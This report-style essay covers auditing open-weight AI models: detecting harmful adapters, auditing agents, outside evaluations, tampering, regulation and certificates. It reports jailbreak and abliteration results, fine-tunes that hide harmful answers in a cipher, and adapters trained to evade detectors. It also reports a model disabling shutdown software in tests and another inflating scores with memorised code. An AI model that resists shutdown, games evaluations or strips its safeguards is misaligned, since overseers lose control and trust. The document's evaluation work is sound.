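A host often doesn't know which concept to look for. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) search for an adapter's main concept without using its name or example pictures. They read the input side of the update, which includes the direction v₁ that the AISI method ignores. A search program assembles words into prompts that match the strongest input directions. The method then generates images from the best prompts, with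 and without the adapter, and picks the prompt whose adapter images are consistent with one another and clearly differ from the base model's.

Each adapter was then tested with two questions, one about its real concept and one about a wrong concept. Precision and recall were both 98.0%, which is consistent with 50 correct answers out of 51 for each type of question. Concept auditing detected all of the real concepts in the same test but had a precision of 91.1%, even though it was given the concept to check.

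The method depends partly on readable trigger words. When the researchers replaced names with meaningless strings, the average distance between the discovered images and the true concept roughly doubled, from 0.129 to 0.252. That is still below their 0.3 cutoff for a match, but not by much.

The researchers also trained adapters specifically to weaken the signal that the search relies on. Of the adapters that still worked, only 4.0% escaped discovery. The test used only one fixed attack, so a more flexible attacker might evade the search more often.

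The method ends by generating pictures, so nobody can lawfully use it to confirm a suspicion of CSAM. For other content, the pictures help a moderator decide whether the adapter breaks a rule. Qiu and colleagues warn that failing to find a concept is not evidence that an adapter is harmless. An auditor should attach the same warning to a clean result from any of these detectors.

### Agents that audit fine-tuned language models

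In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) use an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to screen fine-tuned language models. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a test with 330 harmful requests and write small programs. It then gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. Unlike the image methods, this one has the model generate a lot of output, but the agent chooses what to ask.

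The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. The harmful ones were hard to spot because a content filter would not flag any single training example. One model had learned to answer harmful requests only in a cipher, and it appeared fairly safe on ordinary questions. In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples, asked a harmful question in it and decoded the answer.

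| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% |
| The standard harmful-request test only | 19.4% |
| The training data only | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The 56.2% applies to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and holds its customers' training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight variant usually gets no training data, so the first two rows are closer to an outside auditor's position. An auditor with the weights could also use tools that inspect the model's internals. The agent didn't have these tools, and Egler and colleagues expect them to help.

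The 1% false positive rate rests on little evidence. It means one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, and those were 20 audits each of only five models. Even if all 100 audits had been independent, the true rate could be nearly 5%. Results near such a strict limit are also unstable. When no false alarms were allowed, the agent caught only 6.2% of the harmful fine-tunes with the full set of tools, but 45.3% with one of the smaller sets.

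Some of the agent's false alarms may have been correct from an open-weight auditor's point of view. Egler and colleagues labelled fine-tunes by their purpose, so they counted a high risk score for a fine-tune with a harmless purpose as a mistake. But the agent sometimes gave such a score because the training had weakened the model's refusals. An auditor certifying a harmful-response rate has to count weakened refusals whatever caused them, while a company deciding whether to ban a customer cares about the customer's intention.

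Repeating the audit helped. When a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score, it caught 49.4% of the harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

### Most flags are false when harmful adapters are rare

Suppose a host has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialised for abuse, and runs a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags all 100 harmful adapters and 999 of the other 99,900, so about 91% of the 1,099 flagged adapters are harmless.

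| False positive rate | Harmless adapters flagged | Share of all flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,996 | 98% |
| 1% | 999 | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9% |

The detector is still very useful in this example because it cuts the number of adapters that need attention from 100,000 to about 1,100 without missing a harmful one. But a host that automatically deleted every flagged adapter would remove ten harmless ones for each harmful one, and reporting every uploader to the police would be much worse. Africa and colleagues therefore propose their method as one layer of moderation, alongside checks of descriptions and known images, and suggest using its confidence to decide which adapters to review first.

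Adapters suspected of producing CSAM are hard to review because moderators can't check them by generating a few pictures, as they can with an adapter suspected of imitating a celebrity. Moderators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the adapter's description, the uploader's other files or reports from users.

Running a second detector on the flagged adapters could help. If Gaussian probing and the u₁ method each had a 1% false positive rate and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only about ten harmless adapters. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since both may flag an adapter trained on innocent pictures of children. Requiring both detectors to flag an adapter would also let through every harmful one that either missed.

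A host would also struggle to show that its detector has a low enough false positive rate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 adapters in a row without a false flag, and the host would have to be sure that all of them were harmless. The AUROCs that Africa and colleagues report for age can't replace this test, because an AUROC doesn't give the false positive rate at a particular cut-off.

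### Merged, stacked and private variants

The image methods were all developed for single adapters, but people also share variants in other forms. When someone merges an adapter into an otherwise unchanged base model, a host that has the original weights can subtract them to recover the update. If the person merged several adapters or trained the model further, subtraction gives only the sum of all the changes.

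Africa and colleagues show mathematically that merging can push a harmful adapter's direction out of first place, so u₁ would no longer capture it. Checking several directions solves this only in some cases. Africa and colleagues didn't test any merged adapters, and Qiu and colleagues say their results don't cover merged or quantised adapters.

Stacked adapters are even harder for a host to screen, because the combination exists only on the user's machine. One adapter might be trained on ordinary pictures of children and another on adult sexual content, and the site could accept each one by itself. Yuan and colleagues found that their method still worked when a single adapter had learned two or three concepts, but they left combinations of separate adapters to future work.

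A host can't screen an adapter that is shared privately. The u₁ method could still help investigators who find one on a seized computer, since it needs no description or example pictures.

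## Who audits released models and what the rules allow and require

Companies, charities and government institutes test open-weight models that others have released. None of the assessments described here certified that a model met a stated limit, and most covered only the model as released. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 and proposes four evaluation approaches suited to open weights. Only one family had received all four, and most had received none.

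The main outside assessments differ in who ran them and how much they could see:

| Assessor | Who chose the models and paid | Access | Variants with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | The organisation itself | One prompt, one answer | Two, made by other people |
| Cisco | Cisco, using its own product | Prompts and conversations | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on GLM-5.2 | US government | Downloaded weights | None |
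| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, on Kimi K3 | US and UK governments | A hosted version, before the weights came out | None |
| Anthropic, on GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, a competitor | Downloaded weights | Two, made by Anthropic |

### One question or a whole conversation

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, published a self-funded pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

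Models complied with 17% of requests that declared a harmful purpose and 42% of those that claimed to be for research, although the technical content was the same. Counting refusals would have been misleading because in 15% of the answers the model objected and then supplied the content anyway.

The testers never asked follow-up questions or tried to get round refusals, and they describe all their figures as lower bounds. That's reasonable if the grading didn't count many harmless answers as harmful. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, with about 92 answers per model. By the rule of three, even a model that refused all 92 requests could answer about 3% of similar ones.

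In Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models and also attacked them over longer conversations. The average success rate rose from 13.11% for single prompts to 64.21% for conversations.

The models also ranked differently on conversations than on single prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 tied for the lowest attack success rate on single prompts, at 6.35%, but conversations succeeded against it 54.20% of the time. Google's Gemma-3-1B had the fifth-lowest rate on single prompts, at 15.33%, but the lowest on conversations, at 25.86%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on safety explains the Gemma result. The model's size could also explain it, since Gemma was by far the smallest of the eight models and may have been less able to follow a long conversation.

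The paper reports that conversations were 2 to 10 times as successful as single prompts, but its figures for the eight models give a range of about 1.7 to 8.5.

Cisco sells AI security tools, ran these tests with one of them, and says the findings are meant partly to show the value of such products. Chang and colleagues offer the report without any guarantee and warn that the automated judge may have made mistakes in both directions and that a rerun might give different results. They urge developers to prevent users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, but they didn't test whether any of the eight models could resist this.

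### What the government institutes tested

CAISI had more control over what it tested. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so no filter on Z.ai's service could affect the results. CAISI warns in the report that tests through a company's interface might give different results, especially tests of safeguards.

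CAISI ran a compressed version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits, because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users. To check that compression had not degraded the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. This is good evidence that the model kept its abilities, but little evidence about whether the compressed copy refuses as often as the 16-bit original.

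GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards). But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without malicious framing, it never refused. An auditor who used only the malicious requests would have had a much better impression of the model.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the closed US models did, but CAISI tested the US models with their external filters on and GLM-5.2 without any. This setup matches how people would use each model, but the result doesn't show that the difference comes from the weights.

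CAISI states that it tested no version with the refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only what someone can get by prompting. The assessment therefore supports only a claim about the model as released. CAISI words its findings more carefully than most commercial reports do.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, before the weights came out and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing them. The timing was an advantage, but the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome.

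K3 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI report these limits themselves.

Official scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the exploit benchmark, while CAISI's own report gives 21.4%. A small difference in set-up or scoring is the most likely cause, but if a certificate set the limit at 22%, the choice of score would determine whether the model passed.

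UK AISI chose the two open-weight models in its July 2026 analysis, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight hacking model when it was released. This choice makes sense for tracking the frontier but leaves out the smaller models that most people can run. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune the models for the tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that failed a long attack lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan.

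Both institutes are independent of the developers, but their governments have a stake in the results. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Political interest in the results doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI publishes enough about its methods for others to check many of them. But a Chinese developer could reasonably ask for a second evaluation by an auditor elsewhere.

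One Chinese group does publish such tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, based in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek. Fangcun mostly studied whether the model obeys its operator, rather than whether it resists misuse. In tests that warned of a shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time, compared with 2% when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

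### How the verdict on GLM-5.3 changed with the test

Four organisations tested or reported on the hacking risk of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and they measured different things. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did this with security partners it had vetted. That gave the partners a chance to influence the release, but an assessor the developer selects is not obviously a third party.

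CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 focused on the model's abilities. CAISI found that it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested the official GLM-5.3 weights in October on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. It used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, so its score may overstate how well it would do on code it has never seen.

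As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic abliterated the model, its refusal rate fell to 6%, and an abliterated copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. An auditor who measured only the released model's refusals could have rated it equal to a closed model.

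Fasano and colleagues point out that the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in that comparison, which is a reason for caution, but the abliteration result is what one would expect from earlier work. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the two stripped models, which others had made and published, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

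### Testing an image model can be a crime

An auditor can lawfully ask a language model for help with fraud to see whether it refuses, but the equivalent test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would itself be an offence. In the United States, section 1466A of the federal criminal code bans producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, including computer-generated ones. It punishes attempts the same way as completed offences and has no exception for safety testing, so an auditor could break the law even if the model refused the prompt.

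British law has banned realistic computer-made images of child sexual abuse (which it calls pseudo-photographs) since the 1990s. In November 2025 the government proposed an exception for testing, as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models. The government said it would have experts help design safeguards to keep illegal images from leaking and to protect testers. The amendment also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

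Someone who downloads a model and tests it in good faith gets no protection unless British ministers have designated them, and that authorisation would be no defence in an American court.

The same bill makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This matters to auditors as much as the rule on images, because it can make it illegal to hold an adapter specialised for abuse. Auditors outside the scheme would still have to use harmless substitutes or methods that don't generate images, such as Gaussian probing.

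In the US, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would encourage developers to screen their training data for CSAM. Screening might reduce what a base model learns from such material, but the bill wouldn't allow anyone to test whether a model can generate new CSAM.

### What the EU asks of open-weight providers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

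Article 53 exempts many open-weight providers from the first two duties. To qualify, they must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission interpreted these conditions fairly strictly in its July 2025 guidelines, so a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't count.

The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the provider must then evaluate the model, carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

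Most of the models in the tampering research are well below that line. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that comes to about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

or one-fourteenth of the threshold. The Act therefore doesn't normally require adversarial testing of the small models that people find easiest to modify at home.

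The EU AI Act does not require providers to hire an outside evaluator. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. It's a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI and Mistral signed it, while Meta declined. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to several things that bear on an audit:

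- Qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.
- After release, independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Safeguards have to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute the model.

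The last commitment comes closest to legally requiring tamper testing, because a company that plans to publish the weights can hardly show that its safeguards are robust enough without trying to remove them. But the Code sets no attacker budget and no maximum harmful-response rate, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different tests.

The Code also lets a company give outsiders their access after release by making the weights available for download, which open-weight developers do anyway.

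### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original figure is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

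Hardly any of the variants discussed so far would qualify. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. The computing power needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so someone could repeat that attack more than 500 times and still use less than a third of the original computing power. Merging and abliteration need little or no training.

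A compute threshold sensibly spares hobbyists and small companies from paperwork, but it has very little to do with misuse resistance. Someone can remove all of a model's refusals and publish the result without becoming its provider, though other laws may apply to what they or their users do with it.

### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers open-weight releases. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how involved third-party evaluators were.

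A company could satisfy that rule by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved. That answer could embarrass the company, which may have some value, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee them. It doesn't require an outside audit either.

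A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. It also called for a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough hacking ability to need special attention. A classified test is harder for developers to train for, but an outside auditor can't rerun it, and the public can't see how close a model came to the limit.

China may restrict some releases more directly. Ding and Anderson report that its Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks. Language models that officials judge to be world-leading could also face limits on use abroad. Since anyone abroad can download published weights, such a rule might in practice determine whether a company can release them at all.

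### Should developers have to test for tampering before release?

Tech Against Terrorism wants any developer of a leading open-weight model to try removing the model's safeguards before release and to publish the results. It says it knows of no major release that came with such a test. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss came close, but few other developers have done anything similar. The UK AI Security Institute likewise calls fine-tuning attacks a crucial step before an open release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release.

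Many companies think restricting open models is more dangerous than releasing them. More than 70 defended open weights in a July 2026 letter, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The benefits of open weights are largely undisputed. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and keep using it if its developer changes course. The UK AI Security Institute itself says that open weights support research, let far more people look for flaws and make the market less concentrated.

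Even politicians who worry about Chinese models tend to want more open-weight models, as long as they're American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy, partly because of their cost and the freedom to customise them. It also reported that ordinary evaluations may not detect how the models' behaviour and security differ. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

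The disagreement is partly about what should happen when a model fails. All 21 models in TamperBench had at least one variant that was both capable and harmful, so requiring models to pass such a test would effectively ban the release of models like these. Requiring developers to publish the result would be much milder. Tech Against Terrorism wants publication in every case, and suggests a controlled release, or none, only if the safeguards can be removed and the model is also highly capable. That seems the better rule, because removable refusals matter little if the model contains no dangerous knowledge.

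Cost is a fair objection to detailed tests. TamperBench ran 360 attacks on each model, which a university can manage for a model with 8 billion parameters but probably not for one with 2.8 trillion. Smaller developers could reasonably ask for a cheaper test. A basic check would not cost much, though, since abliteration takes only minutes for some models.

A harder objection is that restraint by one developer may achieve little if another releases a similar model. The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests, and it takes this as a reason for shared standards. The Centre's *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers in which a developer may open a model only as far as the developer has demonstrated its safety. The Centre expects ISO-style formal standards to take too long, and would have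 government AI institutes set risk thresholds and test methods in the meantime.

This would work only if institutes in different countries agreed on the thresholds, and the report concedes that their priorities vary a good deal. It would also give a lot of power to whoever sets the tiers. But a threshold based on a model's ability after tampering would at least apply equally to Chinese and American models, unlike a rule based on the developer's location.

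Z.ai compromised between opening GLM-5.3 at once and keeping it closed. It published the model's hacking scores and gave its security partners two weeks before releasing the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the release as lending credibility to both sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the best available. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare but didn't produce lasting safeguards, as Anthropic's tests showed about six weeks after the announcement.

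## Certificates limited by attacker budget, version and date

An auditor who can't certify that an open-weight model resists misuse could still certify a narrower claim that is true and useful. Two industries already certify products that a determined attacker can eventually defeat, and in both the certifier states what was tested and how strong an attacker it was tested against.

### How a safe gets its grade

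Anyone with enough time and tools can open a safe, so a burglary rating measures how much work it takes. The 15 minutes in the US rating TL-15 include only the time when tools are touching the safe, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) limits the TL-15 test to the door and front face, so a thief who cuts through the back has not shown that the rating was wrong. A separate class, TL-15X6, also covers the body.

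European laboratories combine time and tools in one number. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the European standard of 2012, gives the formula

V = t × c + b

Here t is the total working time in minutes and c is the highest coefficient of any tool used. The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes discovery more likely. The last term, b, adds a fixed value for each tool, based on how hard the tool is to obtain, carry and use.

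If testers open a safe in eight minutes with a tool that has a coefficient of 10 and a fixed value of 35, the result is 8 × 10 + 35 = 115 resistance units. For a full-sized opening, grade II requires at least 80 units and grade III at least 120, so this attack rules out grade III. Under the standard, only two people may work on the safe at once, and they may not pick the lock.

A laboratory testing a safe has to look for the attack that gives the lowest number. The European Certification Body's *Type Test Guide* (2018) tells laboratories to find the most effective permitted tool and lets them repeat any attack they think they carried out badly. They test the most critical models in a product range, and the assessment also covers the other sizes. Extending the result to untested safes is reasonable because one manufacturer controls all the designs, but nobody controls the variants of an open-weight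 model.

Under the guide, the laboratory lists every technical document with its revision and date. The test report becomes the reference for re-assessment if the product's design, its materials or the standard change.

BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), the British edition of the revised European standard, adds a second list of tools to cover new attacks. A safe that passes a test with those tools carries the mark "T2" after its grade, so a buyer can tell which attacks it was tested against.

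### How Common Criteria rates an attacker

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer writes a "security target" that names the product version, its configuration, the threats it must withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a certification body signs the certificate.

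The laboratory also rates how much an attacker would need for each possible attack. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (over six months) | Depends on the attack |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) | Depends on the attack |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (closely held secrets) | 0 |
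| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-built tools) | Depends on the attack |

A product gets no resistance rating if the easiest successful attack on it scores below 10. The minimum score is 10 for resistance to attackers of basic potential, 14 for enhanced-basic, 20 for moderate and 25 for high.

An attack that takes an expert (6 points) a month (4) with specialised equipment (4) scores 14 on an open-weight model, enough for the second-lowest rating. The same effort against a sealed device would score 25 and receive the highest rating, because the device's design is sensitive (7) and access to it is moderately difficult (4). Abliteration with a one-command tool scores zero, since a layman can do it in minutes on a laptop.

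When a developer changes a certified product, it sends the certification body an analysis of the effects. The body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major change needs a new evaluation. The certificate describes resistance to the attacks known when the laboratory evaluated the product. Under the international recognition agreement, certificates normally last five years, and a laboratory can reassess an unchanged product against newer attacks.

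### What carries over to a model

An auditor can identify the exact model with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if even one weight changes. The certificate should include hashes for the weights, the settings and the format in which the model receives messages, because the format alone can change the model's answers. Anyone with a compressed copy can then see that the certificate doesn't cover it, although they can't tell from the hash whether the difference matters.

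The attacker budget should list computing time, training examples, calendar time and skill separately. A limit on training steps would be a poor substitute because, as Casper and colleagues note, even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The auditor should also say where the examples came from, since 50,000 examples from a public dataset cost an attacker far less than 50,000 that an expert has to write.

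A dated attack list does the same job as the tool list for safes. When researchers find a new kind of attack, the auditor can add a second list and a new mark without changing what the old result means.

Each test also needs a rule for what counts as success. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes gun safe tests in which the permitted opening is six square inches at the second level and two at the third. The equivalent rule for a model sets a limit on harmful output and a minimum for general ability, such as 90% of the original model's.

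An auditor who uses an automated judge has to report how often people found it wrong. People who test safes hardly have to worry about scoring errors, because a test block either fits through the hole or doesn't.

The certificate also needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, because attacks, tools and judges improve while the hashed files stay the same. The auditor should retest if someone publishes a successful attack that the audit didn't cover, if new software gives the model an ability it lacked, or if the judge turns out to be less accurate than reported.

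### Where the comparison with safes breaks down

The formula for safes gives extra credit when an attack needs noisy or smoky tools, because someone might notice. Nobody would notice an attack on a downloaded model, and the attacker can restore the original file after every failure. Only the cost of computing has an obvious counterpart in the formula.

Smart card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. For an open-weight model, repeating an attack may take only a download, so a certificate can stay true after it stops being useful. Suppose a certificate covers attackers who spend up to $800, and someone spends $8,000 on a harmful variant and uploads it. The auditor should withdraw the certificate even though its claim about $800 attackers still holds, because anyone can now get the variant for free.

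Withdrawing a certificate achieves less for an open-weight model than for other products. A software company can send its users a security update, which most of them want. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but someone who wants harmful help will keep using the old one. Withdrawing the certificate can still warn businesses and hosting platforms.

### An invented certificate

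The model, the auditor's results and all the numbers below are fictional. Larkspur-8B is a language model whose developer filtered virology out of the training data. The auditor tests whether the model refuses requests for help with fraud, and uses four-option multiple-choice questions to test whether it lacks knowledge of virology.

| Proposed line | What the auditor would sign | Can evidence support it? |
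|---|---|---|
| Object | Larkspur-8B, 16-bit weights, settings and message format, with a hash for each file | Yes, and anyone can check it |
| Released model | At most 0.8% harmful answers to requests like those in the private fraud set, with one try each and no filters (95% confidence). Limit: 1% | Yes, for requests of that kind |
| Refusals after tampering | The auditor removed the refusals in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card | Yes, because one success proves it |
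| Attacker budget | 200 GPU-hours, 50,000 public training examples, 14 days, two engineers experienced in fine-tuning | Yes, as a description of the test |
| Attacks | 12 listed methods, each run with five random seeds, without web search | Yes, from the auditor's records |
| Virology after tampering | Best score by a variant that kept 90% of its general ability: 31%. Limit: 35% | Yes, as the best result the auditor achieved |
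| Budget claim | Nobody within this budget can make a useful variant that scores above 35% | No, only as a judgement |
| Exclusions | Compressed copies, merges, other people's variants, web search, imitation models | No evidence needed |
| Validity | Tests ended on 1 November 2026. Expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs | The test date, yes. Six months is a judgement |
| Overall | "Safe for open release" | No |

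The 0.8% allows for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the auditor collected 3,000 answers, the judge flagged some as harmful, and human reviewers confirmed six of those. The reviewers then read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers and found none harmful. The six confirmed cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.44%, and the clean sample with up to 0.37% more that the judge missed. Each limit uses 97.5% confidence, so the total of about 0.8% holds with at least 95% confidence.

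The 31% is close to the 25% that guessing would give. If the auditor retested the best variant on 1,000 new questions, the variant's true score is probably below 34%. The 3-point margin allows for chance in the choice of questions but not for a better attack.

The statement about refusals has the strongest support, though the developer would like it least. The evidence is much weaker for the claim about attacker budget, which a buyer most wants. If the developer hadn't filtered the training data, the auditor could say almost nothing reassuring beyond how the released file behaves.

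An auditor could still sign the budget claim as a professional judgement. Common Criteria laboratories make a similar judgement when they conclude from analysis and attack tests that no weakness remains that a given attacker could exploit. But they have decades of experience with attacks on some products, such as smart cards. Outside researchers have repeatedly overturned claims that a model resists tampering, so an AI auditor's judgement deserves less trust for now.

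### Grading how sure the auditor is

Brundage and colleagues, from the AI auditing organisation AVERI and many other institutions, propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Unlike a safe's grade, which describes the safe, an AAL does not rate the safeguards themselves, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

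| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
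| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They call the costs very uncertain, but even at the low end, renewing an AAL-1 audit every six months would cost $600,000 a year. A small developer could hardly afford that for a model it gives away.

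The levels don't fit open-weight models well. Someone who downloads a model has the full access to its internals that only AAL-3 auditors get, but may lack the private documents and staff interviews that even AAL-1 auditors get. Separate grades for evidence about the model and evidence about the developer would make more sense.

A bigger problem is that the higher levels rely on monitoring the company. In their example of an AAL-4 conclusion, hardware records confirm that a company has complied with restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities. An auditor could perhaps verify this in the company's data centres, but nobody can monitor fine-tuning on every privately owned computer. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-4 would therefore add a lot of information about the developer but very little about what other people do with the weights.

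An AAL-2 audit before release would still be worthwhile, because the auditor could inspect the training data filter, rerun some of the developer's tampering tests and check that the developer publishes the same file it tested.

Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new audit. A company can at least warn the auditor before it changes a closed model, but people who modify open-weight models have no contract with the auditor and may never announce their changes.

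### Writing the argument out as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use them for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors verify most or all parts of a developer's safety case, and they call for research into safety cases that cover a whole company.

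A safety case for an open-weight model cannot rely on filters, user monitoring or the power to withdraw the model, as one for a closed model can.

For Larkspur-8B, the top claim might be that releasing the weights won't make it materially easier to cause harm with a virus. The developer would need to support at least four further claims:

1. The released model lacks the relevant knowledge.
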